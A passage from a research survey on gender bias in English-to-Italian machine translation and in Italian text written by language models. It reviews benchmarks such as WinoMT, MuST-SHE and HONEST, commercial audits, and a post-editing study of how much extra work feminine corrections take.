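| All women | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Men in typically male jobs | 90.2% | 88.5% | 86.5% |
| Men in typically female jobs | 70.2% | 64.7% | 58.4% |
| Women in typically female jobs | 39.5% | 41.9% | 65.4% |
| Women in typically male jobs | 9.9% | 8.4% | 40.9% |

Stereotypes matter, but the masculine default has a stronger effect in Llama2. Even in typically female jobs, the model got the gender right for 70.2% of the men and only 39.5% of the women. Training on more translations did not improve accuracy for women. Training on instructions, which produced TowerInstruct, more than doubled accuracy for women but lowered it for men by 5.5 points. This could mean that TowerInstruct used the pronoun "she" more reliably, or only that it wrote more feminine forms whatever the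 pronoun was.

### Changing only the pronoun

To tell these explanations apart, the Tilburg researchers compare sentences that differ in a single word. Manna, Alishahi and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Paying Attention to Her?*, give this pair:

- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **she** knows a lot about books.
- The analyst consulted with the librarian because **he** knows a lot about books.

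The Italian should have "la bibliotecaria" for "she" and "il bibliotecario" for "he". A system that writes "la bibliotecaria" both times gets one of the two sentences right, so its ordinary accuracy is 50%, but it has ignored the pronoun. Minimal pair accuracy gives it nothing, because a pair counts only if both translations are right:

minimal pair accuracy = pairs with both genders right ÷ all pairs

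The test has about 1,580 sentence pairs. The 2025 study used three dedicated translation models, OPUS-MT, NLLB-200 and mBART, and all of them passed the librarian pair, but they translated the part about the analyst differently. OPUS-MT wrote "L'analista si è consultato", with a masculine participle, although the English does not give the analyst's gender. NLLB-200 wrote "L'analista ha consultato", which fits an analyst of any gender. In the "he" sentence, mBART wrote "Il analista", which is both masculine and ungrammatical, since the article should be "l'". The test overlooks these differences and counts all the versions as equally correct.

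Over all the pairs, OPUS-MT scored 6.1%, NLLB-200 30.2% and mBART 38.5%. Llama2 scored 13.1%, TowerBase 12.3% and TowerInstruct 36.7%. Choosing genders at random would get a quarter of the pairs right, so Llama2 did worse than chance. Its errors come from defaulting to the masculine, since a system that nearly always does so fails nearly every pair. TowerInstruct used the pronoun to determine gender more often than Llama2, but it was no better at this than mBART, a much smaller model from 2020.

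Of the pairs Llama2 translated correctly, 73.4% were about typically female jobs. A model that favours masculine forms seldom gets the "he" sentence wrong, so whether it gets the pair right depends on the "she" sentence, which is easier when the model already associates the job with women. For "mechanic", Llama2 and TowerBase never produced the feminine "la meccanica". The pairs TowerInstruct got right were split almost evenly between typically female and typically male jobs.

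### Which gender the models choose for "they"

The Tilburg group then replaced "he" and "she" with "they", as in "The developer visited the hairdresser because they needed to cut their hair." Prior bias is the split between masculine and feminine translations of these sentences. Llama2 used the masculine 85.3% of the time, TowerBase 85.6% and TowerInstruct 75.2%.

Unlike the other two scores, prior bias does not count errors. Someone who considers the generic masculine neutral could regard a result of 100% masculine as correct. The score also leaves out every translation in which the analyser finds no gender, so a model would get no credit for often using neutral wording.

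Four invented systems show how the measures complement one another:

| Invented system | Men correct | Women correct | Both correct in a pair | Masculine for "they" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always writes the masculine | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Follows the stereotype of the job | 50% | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Obeys "he" and "she", otherwise writes the masculine | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

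Unlike ordinary accuracy, minimal pair accuracy can distinguish a system that follows stereotypes from one that chooses gender at random. However, a system still gets a perfect minimal pair score if it matches the gender of the pronoun when there is one and always uses the masculine when there isn't.

A real model has since come fairly close to that last case. *From Gender Priors to Contextual Disambiguation in MT* (Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues, November 2026) reports results for Google's open model Gemma2 and two translation models built on it, GemmaX2 and TowerPlus, each with 9 billion parameters. The researchers also repeated the tests of Llama2 and TowerInstruct, with slightly different results from those in March.

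| Model (English to Italian) | Both correct in a pair | Masculine for "they" |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2 | 12.9% | 85.8% |
| TowerInstruct | 33.3% | 76.3% |
| Gemma2 | 10.2% | 85.7% |
| GemmaX2 | 43.2% | 78.1% |
| TowerPlus | 64.3% | 89.1% |

TowerPlus was the best at matching the gender of the English pronoun, but it also had the strongest tendency to use the masculine when no pronoun indicated gender. The March study had linked instruction training to a weaker masculine default, and TowerPlus shows that this link does not always hold.

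Manna and colleagues also examined the translation models' attention heads, small components that carry information from one word to another. They found the heads that drew most on the pronoun while the model was writing the profession, then switched off up to 20 of them. As a control, they switched off heads at random. Without the pronoun-reading heads, the models had much more trouble producing the feminine, while the masculine was largely unaffected. The models apparently default to the masculine, so a high score for men is weak evidence that a model used the pronoun "he".

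All five models did worse in Italian than in Spanish, French or German. TowerPlus got both sentences right in 87.0% of the Spanish pairs, 79.9% of the German and 70.5% of the French. Part of the difference may come from the scoring, because Italian and French both shorten the article to "l'" before a vowel, which leaves the analyser unable to identify the gender of many nouns.

### How far to trust the automatic scores

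To check their method, Stanovsky and colleagues had two native speakers label the gender in 100 translations for each service and language. The program's labels matched theirs 87% of the time on average, close to the 90% agreement between the speakers. That is good enough to reveal a gap of 50 points between men and women, but differences of two or three points between systems mean little.

In the March study, the analyser found no gender in 9.4% of Llama2's translations, 10.3% of TowerBase's and 12.8% of TowerInstruct's. The test counted all of these as wrong, which may have understated the models' accuracy. Some were bad translations or alignment failures, but others could have been good Italian, such as "l'insegnante" (the teacher), which has the same form for a man or a woman. According to the Tilburg group, counting every such case as correct would not change the general conclusions.

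The overall scores also seem to count all 240 sentences with a neutral pronoun as failures. Llama2's overall score of 48.9% matches its separate results for men and women if those sentences are counted this way. Without them, its score would be 52.1%, and TowerInstruct's would rise from 58.6% to 62.5%. The separate figures for men and women are therefore safer to quote.

Individual examples can mislead as well. The Tilburg papers repeatedly use a sentence in which a cook makes soup for "the housekeeper because he helped clean the room". ChatGPT translated "housekeeper" as the feminine "la governante" in March 2025, September 2025 and July 2026. It did ignore "he", but the masculine "il governante" means a ruler, so it would have had to find a different word, such as "il domestico". A sentence about a farmer is better evidence. In September 2025, ChatGPT used the masculine "il contadino" for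 a farmer referred to as "she" in the English sentence, although the feminine "contadina" is an ordinary word.

WinoMT has also been public since 2019, and Stanovsky and colleagues warned that developers could easily tailor a system to it. Its sentences may also be in the training data of recent models. A very high score from a new model would be more convincing if the model also did well on sentences that could not have been in its training data.

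### Real speech and commercial services

MuST-SHE, which appeared in the last section as a source of recordings, was designed as a test of gender in real language. Bentivogli, Savoldi and colleagues (2020), in *Gender in Danger?*, selected 1,062 English passages from TED talks in which at least one neutral English word needs a gendered Italian one. They divided the passages according to where the clue to gender is:

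- In 560 passages, only the speaker's voice gives it. A woman says "I was born and brought up in Mumbai", and the Italian should be "Sono nata e cresciuta a Mumbai".
- In 502 passages, the words give it, through a pronoun such as "she", a noun such as "mom" or a first name.

Each passage comes with a correct Italian translation and a copy in which only the genders are wrong ("Sono nato e cresciuto"). A program can then search a system's output for each gendered word and check which version it matches. Masculine and feminine cases are about equally common, so a system can't score well by choosing one gender throughout.

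*Good, but not always Fair* (Piazzolla, Savoldi and Bentivogli, 2023) uses MuST-SHE to compare three commercial services, based on translations collected on 4 November 2022. As in the speech experiment, the scores cover only the words that a service produced in one of the two expected forms, which in Italian was about 70% of the words tested.

| English to Italian, November 2022 | Words covered | Correct gender |
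|---|---|---|
| DeepL | 70.5% | 77.4% |
| ModernMT | 69.2% | 71.8% |
| Google Translate | 68.7% | 71.3% |

These averages combine very different results for women and men. Google got only 48.95% of the words right when the expected form was feminine, while accuracy on masculine forms averaged around 90% across the services and the three languages in the study.

When the English text contained a clue to gender, the services usually followed it, and the gap in accuracy between feminine and masculine words shrank to 12 points at most. In one long sentence about a woman standing outside in the rain while her house burned, ModernMT correctly made "barefoot" feminine ("scalza"), even though the "she" it depended on came many words earlier. When only the speaker's voice revealed the gender, Google got 9.2% of the feminine words right and DeepL 36.7%. All three services used the masculine "scienziato"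 when translating a woman's sentence "As a scientist, I have access to high-tech equipment".

Google received only text, which did not identify the speaker, so a score of 9.2% does not mean that it misinterpreted the English. The score shows how often a woman translating sentences about herself would have got the right form by chance. A man would have got it far more often. The earlier study by Bentivogli and colleagues shows that the missing information is what matters. They tested a system that transcribed speech and then translated the transcript. For women talking about themselves, it used the feminine for 15.9% of the words and the masculine for 34.5%. When the researchers added a tag with the speaker's gender to each sentence, the figures changed to 43.0% and 10.4%.

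The gap in accuracy between masculine and feminine words was widest for nouns. The services translated over 95% of the masculine nouns as masculine, but got fewer than half of the feminine ones right in every case except DeepL's Italian, which reached 57.4%. The nouns that all three services got wrong for women were prestigious ones: "historian", "scientist", "professor", "researcher", "expert" and "college graduate". Errors in the other direction were rare. In one, Google and ModernMT both used the feminine "bugiarda" ("liar") for a man who complained that someone had been making a liar out of him.

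Some of the missing 30% of words come from correct translations. For "I'm going to show you exactly what I brought", the reference translation has "cosa mi sono portata", with a feminine participle. DeepL wrote "cosa ho portato", which is correct for a speaker of any gender. The scoring program could not match this to the feminine or masculine form, so it left the sentence out. As with prior bias, avoiding gender does not raise a service's score, and these figures cover only the cases in which the service chose a gender.

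DeepL handled feminine forms best in all three languages, but it did not always have the highest score for overall quality. Piazzolla and colleagues conclude that a system that translates well overall does not necessarily translate gender well, so users can learn little about the masculine default from a company's claims about overall quality.

### Following each person through a text

gENder-IT, a collection made from MuST-SHE, labels every person mentioned, while MuST-SHE checks only selected words. *Gender Bias in Machine Translation and The Era of Large Language Models* (Vanmassenhove, 2024) describes how the MuST-SHE passages were split into sentences and each English noun or pronoun for a person was tagged as female, male or ambiguous. Numbers show which words refer to the same person. First names count as clues to gender in MuST-SHE but not in gENder-IT, so a sentence that is clear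 in MuST-SHE can be ambiguous in gENder-IT.

Rescigno and colleagues relabelled these English sentences under their ConGA guidelines and had TowerInstruct and mBART translate them. A linguist then marked every Italian word that showed a person's gender. A program compared the two languages person by person, with these results:

| Person in the English → Italian form | TowerInstruct | mBART |
|---|---|---|
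| Ambiguous → masculine | 215 | 221 |
| Ambiguous → feminine | 35 | 29 |
| Man → masculine | 173 | 165 |
| Man → feminine | 0 | 2 |
| Woman → feminine | 104 | 88 |
| Woman → masculine | 8 | 25 |
| No matching gendered word | 488 | 493 |

When they assigned a gender to an ambiguous person, TowerInstruct used the masculine 86% of the time and mBART 88%. However, almost half of the 1,023 people mentioned in the English had no matching gendered word in the Italian, so a masculine default affects fewer sentences than a reader might infer from these percentages.

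The results for women are much better in ConGA than in WinoMT. TowerInstruct gave 104 women the feminine and 8 the masculine, which is 93% correct, compared with 52.0% in WinoMT's constructed sentences. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because WinoMT counts undetected genders as errors and ConGA excludes unmatched people. WinoMT's sentences are also deliberately difficult. Each one mentions two people, so the system has to work out which one the pronoun refers to, and that person often has an unexpected job. WinoMT scores are a good measure of how well a system resists stereotypes, but they exaggerate how often it would get a woman's gender wrong in an ordinary text.

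Both systems still make strange mistakes on real speech. One speaker says that many women had to leave work once they got married because their husbands "wouldn't let them work". Both systems correctly translated "married" as the feminine plural "sposate", but then used the masculine pronoun "li" for the same women.

Only one linguist labelled the translations, so it is unknown how often a second would have disagreed. The 215 and 221 masculine cases also include overextended masculines, which the guidelines class as masculine rather than neutral. In a sentence about people who interrogated a suspect, for example, "they were completely convinced" became "erano completamente convinti", the form a grammar book would recommend for a mixed group. A reader who accepts the masculine plural as neutral would want to subtract such cases, but the published counts don't separate them from those about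 a single person, such as an "I" or a "you".

Vanmassenhove tested whether the chatbot GPT-3.5, now several generations old, would offer a choice of gender when translating 50 sentences from gENder-IT. When asked only for a translation, it covered all the valid genders in five sentences. In three of those it gave both endings, as in "voltato/a" (turned), and in the other two it used wording that showed no gender. When asked explicitly for every gender alternative, it got 16 sentences completely right but introduced errors in 17. For example, it offered to replace a speaker's mother with a father, a brother or a sister, and gave "gynaecologist" as an alternative to "psychiatrist".

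### Single words and similarity scores

Mohammadi, Tamborini and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Gender Stereotypes and Biases in Automated Translation from English to Italian*, used Google Translate to translate 333 separate words without any context. They took the words from a published list of pairs, such as "sewing" and "carpentry", that an earlier program had associated with "she" and "he". They classed 157 of the English words as neutral. Of these, 91 became masculine in Italian, 32 became feminine and 34 stayed neutral.

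Much of the apparent masculine default, a ratio of almost three to one, may not concern people, because the list includes sports, objects and adjectives as well as jobs. "Beard" appears among the examples as a masculine word that became feminine, but only because the Italian "barba" is grammatically feminine. "Maternal" counts as a shift from feminine to masculine because Google gave "materno", the masculine singular form in which Italian dictionaries list adjectives. Counting only nouns for people would be more informative.

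The study's main method measures associations between words. FastText, a program that learns from large amounts of text, represents each word as a list of numbers, and words that occur in similar contexts get similar lists. The researchers calculated how similar each word was to "she" and to "he" and subtracted one score from the other. They did the same in Italian with "lei" and "lui".

| Word | Similarity to "she" or "lei" | Similarity to "he" or "lui" | Difference |
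|---|---|---|---|
| nurse | 0.556 | 0.241 | +0.315 |
| infermiera | 0.624 | 0.419 | +0.205 |
| architect | 0.211 | 0.065 | +0.146 |
| architetto | 0.332 | 0.422 | −0.090 |
| architetta | 0.49 | 0.38 | +0.11 |

In English, more than 69% of the words were closer to "she", but in Italian only 45% were closer to "lei". One reason for the change is that the ending chosen in translation can reverse a word's apparent gender association. Google translated "architect" as the masculine "architetto", which is closer to "lui", while the feminine "architetta" would have been closer to "lei".

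Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that most of the bias comes from word representations like FastText's, not from the translation step. Their experiment cannot establish this, because FastText is separate from Google Translate, whose internal representations they did not examine. FastText's scores are also a doubtful measure of stereotypes, since they place both "architect" and "surgeon" closer to "she" than to "he".

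### Offering both forms, and newer models

A translation system can handle an ambiguous source by showing the user both translations. According to Piazzolla and colleagues, Google's website has done this for some very short inputs since 2018, so "cousin" brings up both "cugino" and "cugina". In 2023 the feature did not work for longer sentences. DeepL offered a list of alternatives, but chose them mainly for variety of wording, so users might not find a feminine form. For "you are a bad friend" it gave "sei un pessimo amico", "sei un cattivo amico" and "sei una cattiva amica". ModernMT had announced no measures on gender. The audit obtained its translations through the companies' APIs, so its scores do not reflect any alternatives shown on the websites.

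Listing every version quickly becomes impractical as texts get longer. A sentence with three people of ambiguous gender has eight possible combinations of masculine and feminine, and a user who doesn't read Italian would have trouble choosing among them. Neutral wording avoids the choice but requires more rewriting.

Researchers have not yet published a full English–Italian test of the leading commercial models of 2026. The newest systems with complete scores are GemmaX2 and TowerPlus. Manna and colleagues report that these perform about as well as leading commercial systems on standard translation benchmarks, but in the 2022 audit, general translation quality was a poor predictor of how systems handled gender. The Tilburg papers provide only one pair of sentences for ChatGPT in 2026, and the detailed results for Google and DeepL are four years old.

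The newest models do not all behave alike either. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* (2026) reports how often ten models attributed stereotypically feminine or masculine phrases to the opposite gender. GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 treated the two kinds of phrase almost equally. Gemini 3.1 Pro made the switch much more often for feminine phrases (an index of 0.311) than for masculine ones (0.013), while Mistral Small 4 made it more often for masculine phrases. The study did not test translation, but its results are a good reason not to assume that one new model's Italian will resemble another's.

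Newer models will probably follow clues such as "she" better than Llama2 did, because that skill improved greatly between Llama2 and TowerPlus. The same results provide no evidence that the masculine default will fade. "I am a scientist" does not indicate the speaker's gender, however capable the model, so the translation will depend on whether developers have trained the model to ask, offer both forms or look for gender-neutral wording.

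## Tests of what language models write in Italian

When a model composes Italian instead of translating from English, the user's prompt often limits its choice of gender. "Scrivi una storia su un chirurgo" (write a story about a surgeon) contains a masculine article and noun, so a male surgeon in the story would be weak evidence of bias in the model. Some researchers avoid this by naming a real woman or by using job titles that have only one form. As a result, most Italian studies measure how models refer to women or which jobs they associate with women, and few measure which gendered endings models use when the prompt leaves the choice open.

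### Biographies and women's titles

In *Giorgia Meloni, Meloni o la Meloni?*, De Cesare compared 168 ChatGPT biographies of 34 women with the Italian Wikipedia articles on the same women. ChatGPT wrote the biographies in the first half of 2023, when it ran on GPT-3.5. The prompt asked for a 1,000-word text explaining who the woman was. De Cesare counted how often the texts put the definite article before a woman's surname, as in "la Meloni", which Alma Sabatini had advised against.

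| How the text names the woman | ChatGPT | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Full name ("Giorgia Meloni") | 537 (46%) | 308 (57%) |
| Surname only ("Meloni") | 553 (48%) | 126 (24%) |
| Article and surname ("la Meloni") | 67 (6%) | 103 (19%) |

When the texts referred to a woman by her surname alone, ChatGPT added the article "la" 11% of the time and Wikipedia 45%. The rates varied a lot from woman to woman. Wikipedia wrote "la Montessori" all 22 times, while ChatGPT never did. ChatGPT wrote "la Cortellesi" all 17 times, while Wikipedia did so only once in seven.

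De Cesare concludes that ChatGPT's texts were more politically correct and up to date than Wikipedia's. One possible reason ChatGPT left out the article before women's surnames is the influence of English, which has no such article and dominates the training data. One of the 168 biographies came out in English. Another possible reason is that newspapers mention far more men than women, and men's surnames normally have no article. In that case, ChatGPT was applying the usual pattern for men to women, which could also produce "il ministro" for a woman minister. The result is therefore weak evidence against a masculine default.

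De Cesare did not count job titles, but one appears in a translation example in *Challenging the Abilities of Large Language Models in Italian* (Nissim, Croce and colleagues, 2025). The paper presents CALAMITA, a large collection of Italian tests, and the results of four open models on it. Given an English sentence about the new labour minister, Nunzia Catalfo, the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, wrote "la nuova Ministra". Llama 3.1 8B and Minerva-7B wrote "il nuovo Ministro", and ANITA-8B mixed the two forms in "la nuova Ministro". The largest model may have encoded the fact that Catalfo is a woman, but one sentence isn't enough to show how often any of the models would get a title right.

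### Job advertisements

In *L'intelligenza artificiale generativa al servizio della parità di genere*, De Cesare (2025) tested whether models could remove the masculine from job advertisements. The Swiss federal administration recommends shortened pairs such as "collaboratore/trice" in its Italian advertisements, but its offices also use the masculine, as in "psicologo" (psychologist). De Cesare took 15 of these advertisements, changed every gendered form to the masculine and gave them to nine models in May 2024. The analysis covers 11 of the 15 advertisements.

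In the simplest prompt, De Cesare told the nine models to apply "lo sdoppiamento contratto" (contracted doubling) to the sentences. Eight returned every noun and adjective unchanged. Only ChatGPT-4 produced pairs, including "Esperta/o" (expert) and "Architetta/o" (architect). When De Cesare added three examples, eight of the nine wrote pairs. The OpenAI and Mistral models mostly got them right, while the Qwen and Meta models often just added -a, giving "collaboratore/a" and "Giurista/a", although "giurista" (legal expert) already refers to both women and men. Adding a definition did not help further, and Intel's model then produced "Ingegnere cyber donna" (woman cyber engineer).

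The first result probably reflects a misinterpreted instruction rather than a strong tendency to use the masculine. The instruction used the specialist term "sdoppiamento contratto", and three examples were enough to change the outcome. Still, if a user's draft is in the masculine and the instruction is unclear, the masculine is likely to stay.

The models were rewriting text, so this test doesn't show which job titles they would make masculine in an advertisement written from scratch. A test of that could compare their output with existing counts from human writing, such as Perra's or those in a 2017 study that De Cesare cites, in which "ingegnere" appeared 28 times and "ingegnera" never.

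In *Gender Bias in Generative AI-assisted Recruitment Processes*, Ullasci, Rondina and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 suggest jobs for 24 invented Italian graduates under 35, balanced by gender, age, experience and field. The suggested job titles and industries did not differ significantly between women and men, but the adjectives did, with GPT-5 tending to describe the women as emotional and empathetic and the men as strategic and analytical. With only 24 profiles, the study could easily have missed a modest difference in the jobs. It also measured what GPT-5 associates with each gender, not whether it would write "ingegnere" or "ingegnera".

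### Counting masculine generics in ordinary replies

The closest thing to a direct test of free writing is in French, which has masculine generics too. Doyen and Todirascu (2025), in *Man Made Language Models?*, counted masculine generics in replies to everyday requests, and knew of no earlier study that had done so. Their method has four main steps:

1. They built a list of 16,652 French nouns for people, using dictionaries and a program that separates human from non-human nouns.
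2. They collected requests and removed those that seemed to be about a particular person, for example because they contained a name.
3. They sent 10,000 requests without masculine generics, and 4,556 with them, to six models: GPT-4o mini, Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 8B, Ministral 8B and Mistral Small 3.
4. A program searched the replies for masculine generics, neutral nouns and forms that include both genders. GPT-4o mini then checked whether each noun really referred to a person, since "facteur" can mean a postman or a factor.

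On average, 27.57% of replies to the requests without masculine generics contained one. That figure is low mainly because many replies mentioned no people. Among replies that did, roughly 69% to 76% contained a masculine generic. Masculine generics made up 54% to 59% of the models' nouns for people, neutral nouns such as "personne" made up 15% to 18%, and forms that include both genders made up under 1%.

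Doyen and Todirascu ran the same count on two sets of replies written by people. Masculine generics made up 61% of the nouns referring to people in one set and 65% in the other, slightly more than in any model's replies. However, the share of replies containing a masculine generic was significantly lower in one of the human sets than for any model, so the result of the comparison depends on whether one counts nouns or replies.

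When the request contained a masculine generic, the share of replies with one nearly tripled, to 78.55%. Some of that increase may be due to other differences between the requests, since these were not the same requests with new wording, and all of them mentioned people. The share of nouns is a fairer comparison, and it rose less, to between 77% and 80%. To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to send the same request twice, once with "les candidats" and once with a neutral phrase.

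An Italian version would need its own list of nouns, and it should also count other words that show the user's gender. A chatbot that greets someone with "Benvenuto!" (welcome) or asks "Sei pronto?" (are you ready?) uses the masculine for a user whose gender may be unknown. "Ti do il benvenuto" (I welcome you) and "Possiamo iniziare?" (can we start?) would suit anyone. None of the studies in this section measured how chatbots address Italian users. A simple test would be to send some messages with no clue to the user's gender and others in which the user writes "sono stanca" (I am tired, feminine), then count the masculine and feminine endings that refer to the user in the replies.

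### Which jobs models associate with men

*Investigating Gender Bias in Large Language Models for the Italian Language* (Ruzzetti, Onorati and colleagues, 2023) tested 11 models on 171 professions in which Italian men greatly outnumber women. In sentences such as "ingegnere è una professione da..." (engineer is a profession for a...), it compared the probability of "uomo" (man) with that of "donna" (woman).

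Feminine titles like "ingegnera" are rare, and a rare word might confuse a model. Ruzzetti and colleagues therefore added together the results for both forms of the title:

probability of "donna" = p(donna | ingegnere) + p(donna | ingegnera)

They did the same for "uomo", averaging over three wordings of the sentence and two words for each gender. A model's bias score is the share of the 171 professions for which the male word was more likely. The largest BLOOM model scored 1.00, so it linked every profession to men, and LLaMA-13b scored 0.988. The four larger XGLM models scored between 0.567 and 0.766. GePpeTto, a small Italian model, had the lowest score, 0.433, but still linked 86% of the scientific and intellectual professions to men.

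Ruzzetti and colleagues treat 0.5 as the score of an unbiased model, which is debatable. Men are the majority in all 171 professions on the list, so a model with accurate knowledge of the Italian labour market could score 1.00. A score of 0.5 would mean it linked half of these mostly male jobs to women. The list also has no mostly female professions, so a high score could reflect a general preference for "uomo" as easily as a stereotype about engineers. Adding mostly female professions, such as nurses and nursery teachers, would separate these two explanations.

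Giachino, Rondina and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gender Stereotype Representation in Large Language Models*, used questions that have no correct answer. In one, a manager and an assistant talk on the phone because "lei" (she) was late for the morning shift, and the model has to say briefly who was late. Other versions have "lui" (he) or reverse the order of the jobs. The researchers sent 60 such prompts 30 times each to gpt-4o-mini and gemini-1.5-flash, collecting 3,600 replies. These are the shares of usable answers that named the more senior person:

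| Jobs | Gemini, "lui" | Gemini, "lei" | ChatGPT, "lui" | ChatGPT, "lei" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or assistant | 69% | 0% | 94% | 3% |
| Head teacher or teacher | 36% | 0% | 32% | 7% |
| Chef or sous chef | 54% | 7% | 62% | 11% |

The pronoun made a large difference in every pair. Both models usually chose the teacher even for "lui", so their answers for "lei" in that row partly reflect a preference for "teacher" regardless of the pronoun. The instruction to answer briefly also discouraged the best reply, which is that the answer can't be determined from the sentence.

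Giachino and colleagues describe their prompts as ungendered, but three of the five basic sentences contain a masculine plural participle, such as "si sono incontrati" (they met). This probably did not cause the result, because in a sentence with "lei" (she) the masculine participle implies that the other person is a man but does not indicate which of the two jobs the woman has. The wording does show how easily the overextended masculine gets into an Italian test, even one about gender.

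The job titles in the experiment all had to have the same form for women and men, so that they would not reveal gender. The results are therefore good evidence of a stereotype about seniority in two models that are now old, but they do not show whether the models use the masculine by default. A model could assign the manager's job to women half the time and still write "i direttori" for a mixed group.

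### HONEST and the problem of avoided answers

HONEST, which Nozza and colleagues published in 2021 and which has an Italian version, measures how often models complete sentences about women and men with hurtful words. An Italian prompt might begin "La donna è una..." (the woman is a...). A program compares the model's most likely completions with a list of hurtful words. As *FairLangProc* (2025), a guide to a software package for measuring bias, sets out, the score is:

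HONEST = completions containing a listed word ÷ (number of prompts × completions per prompt)

A lower score is better, but the denominator counts every completion, including useless ones, so a model that returned only punctuation would get the best possible score, zero. *Measuring Harmful Representations in Scandinavian Language Models* (2022) reports that two models with very low scores, SwedishBERT2 and DanishRoBERTa, mostly returned nonsense such as punctuation.

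Refusals can hide bias in the same way. Suppose a chatbot receives 100 prompts about women and 100 about men. It completes all the sentences about men, and five contain an insult. It declines 90 of those about women, and five of the remaining ten contain an insult. Its HONEST score is 0.05 for both groups, although half of its natural completions about women were insulting, compared with 5% of those about men. A fair report would give the share of natural completions as well as the score, and treat a model that produced very few natural completions as untested.

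HONEST also can't detect a masculine default, however natural the completions, because the beginning of each sentence has already fixed the person's gender.

### Biases that run against men

Some of the best evidence that models do not simply favour men comes from the University of Milan-Bicocca, although the prompts were in English. In 2024 Raluca Fulgu and Valerio Capraro gave OpenAI's models short phrases written as if by a child, for example about a favourite doll or a Superman figure, and asked for the name, age and gender of a possible writer. Their index runs from 0, when every answer fits the stereotype, to 1, when every answer goes against it. The results below for the three older models come from Maier (2026), *When Inclusion Turns Upside-Down*, and those for GPT-5.5 come from *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous*, in which Capraro and Edoardo Bolzoni repeated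 the test on ten newer models.

| Model | Feminine phrases | Masculine phrases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.050 | 0.535 |
| GPT-4 | 0.043 | 0.312 |
| GPT-4o | 0.027 | 0.250 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.098 | 0.093 |

GPT-3.5 attributed about half of the masculine phrases to girls but hardly any feminine ones to boys. Fulgu and Capraro blamed this imbalance on fine-tuning, the further training that developers use to shape a model's answers, rather than on the original training text. The imbalance had disappeared by GPT-5.5. Of the ten newer models, five showed no significant difference, three went against the stereotype more often for feminine phrases, and two did so more often for masculine ones. For one of those two, Claude Sonnet 4.6, the difference was no longer significant when Bolzoni and Capraro excluded the control phrases that stated the writer's gender.

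Their other test produced much larger gaps. They asked each model 50 times whether it was acceptable to abuse or torture a woman, or a man, to prevent a nuclear apocalypse, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). For abuse, GPT-5.5 averaged 1.04 for a woman and 6.10 for a man, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 1.48 and 7.00. But three models gave the same answer regardless of the victim's gender. Llama 4 Scout and Microsoft Copilot always answered 1, and DeepSeek V4-Flash always answered 7.

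Neither test measures grammatical defaults. Attributing a phrase about football to a girl is a guess about one imagined person, whereas a masculine generic typically refers to a group or to nobody in particular. The findings still matter for explaining the masculine default. If Fulgu and Capraro are right, fine-tuning can move a model's choice of gender well away from the pattern in its training text, and developers might be able to change its Italian endings the same way, deliberately or by accident.

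## What masculine defaults cost people who correct translations

A masculine default in a translation creates work when the text is about a woman. Even where the masculine is acceptable Italian, a woman translating her own biography has to change it, while a man can usually leave it as it is.

In *What the Harm?*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2024) measured how much extra work masculine defaults make for people who correct translations. They first searched the main archive of language technology research and found 105 papers on gender in machine translation. Only 24 involved people in assessing the problem, and 18 of those asked them to judge a system's output rather than studying them as users whom the bias might affect.

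### The editing experiment

In the study, 88 people did post-editing, which means correcting a machine translation by hand. Google Translate had translated samples of 250 sentences from English into Italian, Spanish or German. One person edited each translation to refer to women, and another edited it to refer to men. Each participant edited about 15 sentences in each gender and never saw the same translation twice, so nobody could work faster by remembering a sentence. The researchers varied which gender came first and did not tell participants the purpose of the study.

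There were three Italian samples:

- Wikipedia sentences with no clue to gender, such as one beginning "Hatoyama worked as assistant professor".
- Wikipedia sentences with a clue, in two versions, such as "She was appointed Archdeacon of Lismore" and the same sentence with "He". Google translated each version separately, so it could get both right.
- Sentences from TED talks in which speakers refer to themselves, such as "I immediately began to doubt myself".

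For Italian, 46 professional translators edited the translations. Fourteen high-school students with good English also edited the ambiguous Wikipedia sample. Savoldi and colleagues asked everyone to correct the gender and otherwise fix only what was essential.

The researchers recorded the editing time and the number of sentences changed. They also calculated HTER, a measure of editing that Snover, Dorr and colleagues (2006) introduced in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation*. An edit is an insertion, a deletion, a replacement or a move:

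HTER = edits ÷ words in the corrected translation × 100

For example, turning "Sono un ricercatore italiano" (I am an Italian researcher) into "Sono una ricercatrice italiana" takes three replacements in a four-word sentence, so the HTER is 75.

### Time and edits in Italian

Each cell gives the feminine figure first and the masculine second. The times are totals for 250 sentences.

| Italian sample | Editors | Time | HTER | Sentences changed |
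|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, ambiguous | Professionals | 2h38 / 0h57 | 16.51 / 5.47 | 243 / 70 |
| Wikipedia, ambiguous | Students | 2h08 / 0h29 | 13.18 / 1.79 | 242 / 38 |
| Wikipedia, clear gender | Professionals | 2h58 / 2h11 | 8.17 / 5.16 | 142 / 83 |
| TED talks | Professionals | 2h33 / 1h27 | 8.07 / 3.16 | 226 / 58 |

The feminine versions took significantly more time and editing in every sample. For the ambiguous Wikipedia sentences, the difference was 101 minutes, or about 24 seconds per sentence. By Savoldi and colleagues' figures, the feminine versions in this sample took 2.8 times as long and three times as many edits, although they write that the feminine took around four times the effort.

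The gap comes from how many sentences needed changing, not from how hard each one was to change. When professionals edited an ambiguous Wikipedia sentence, they spent an average of 39 seconds on it for the feminine version and 49 for the masculine. Changing "professore" to "professoressa" is quick, but they had to make such corrections in nearly every sentence for the feminine version, while for the masculine they left 180 of the 250 sentences unchanged.

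Those 180 sentences counted as taking no time, although somebody had to read them to see that they were fine, so the true ratio is probably smaller. If reading and approving a sentence took ten seconds, the totals would be about 2h39 and 1h27. The feminine would then take 1.8 times as long instead of 2.8, but the difference would still be more than an hour.

A clear gender clue in the English, such as "she", reduced the gap, but correcting translations into the feminine still took 47 minutes longer than correcting them into the masculine.

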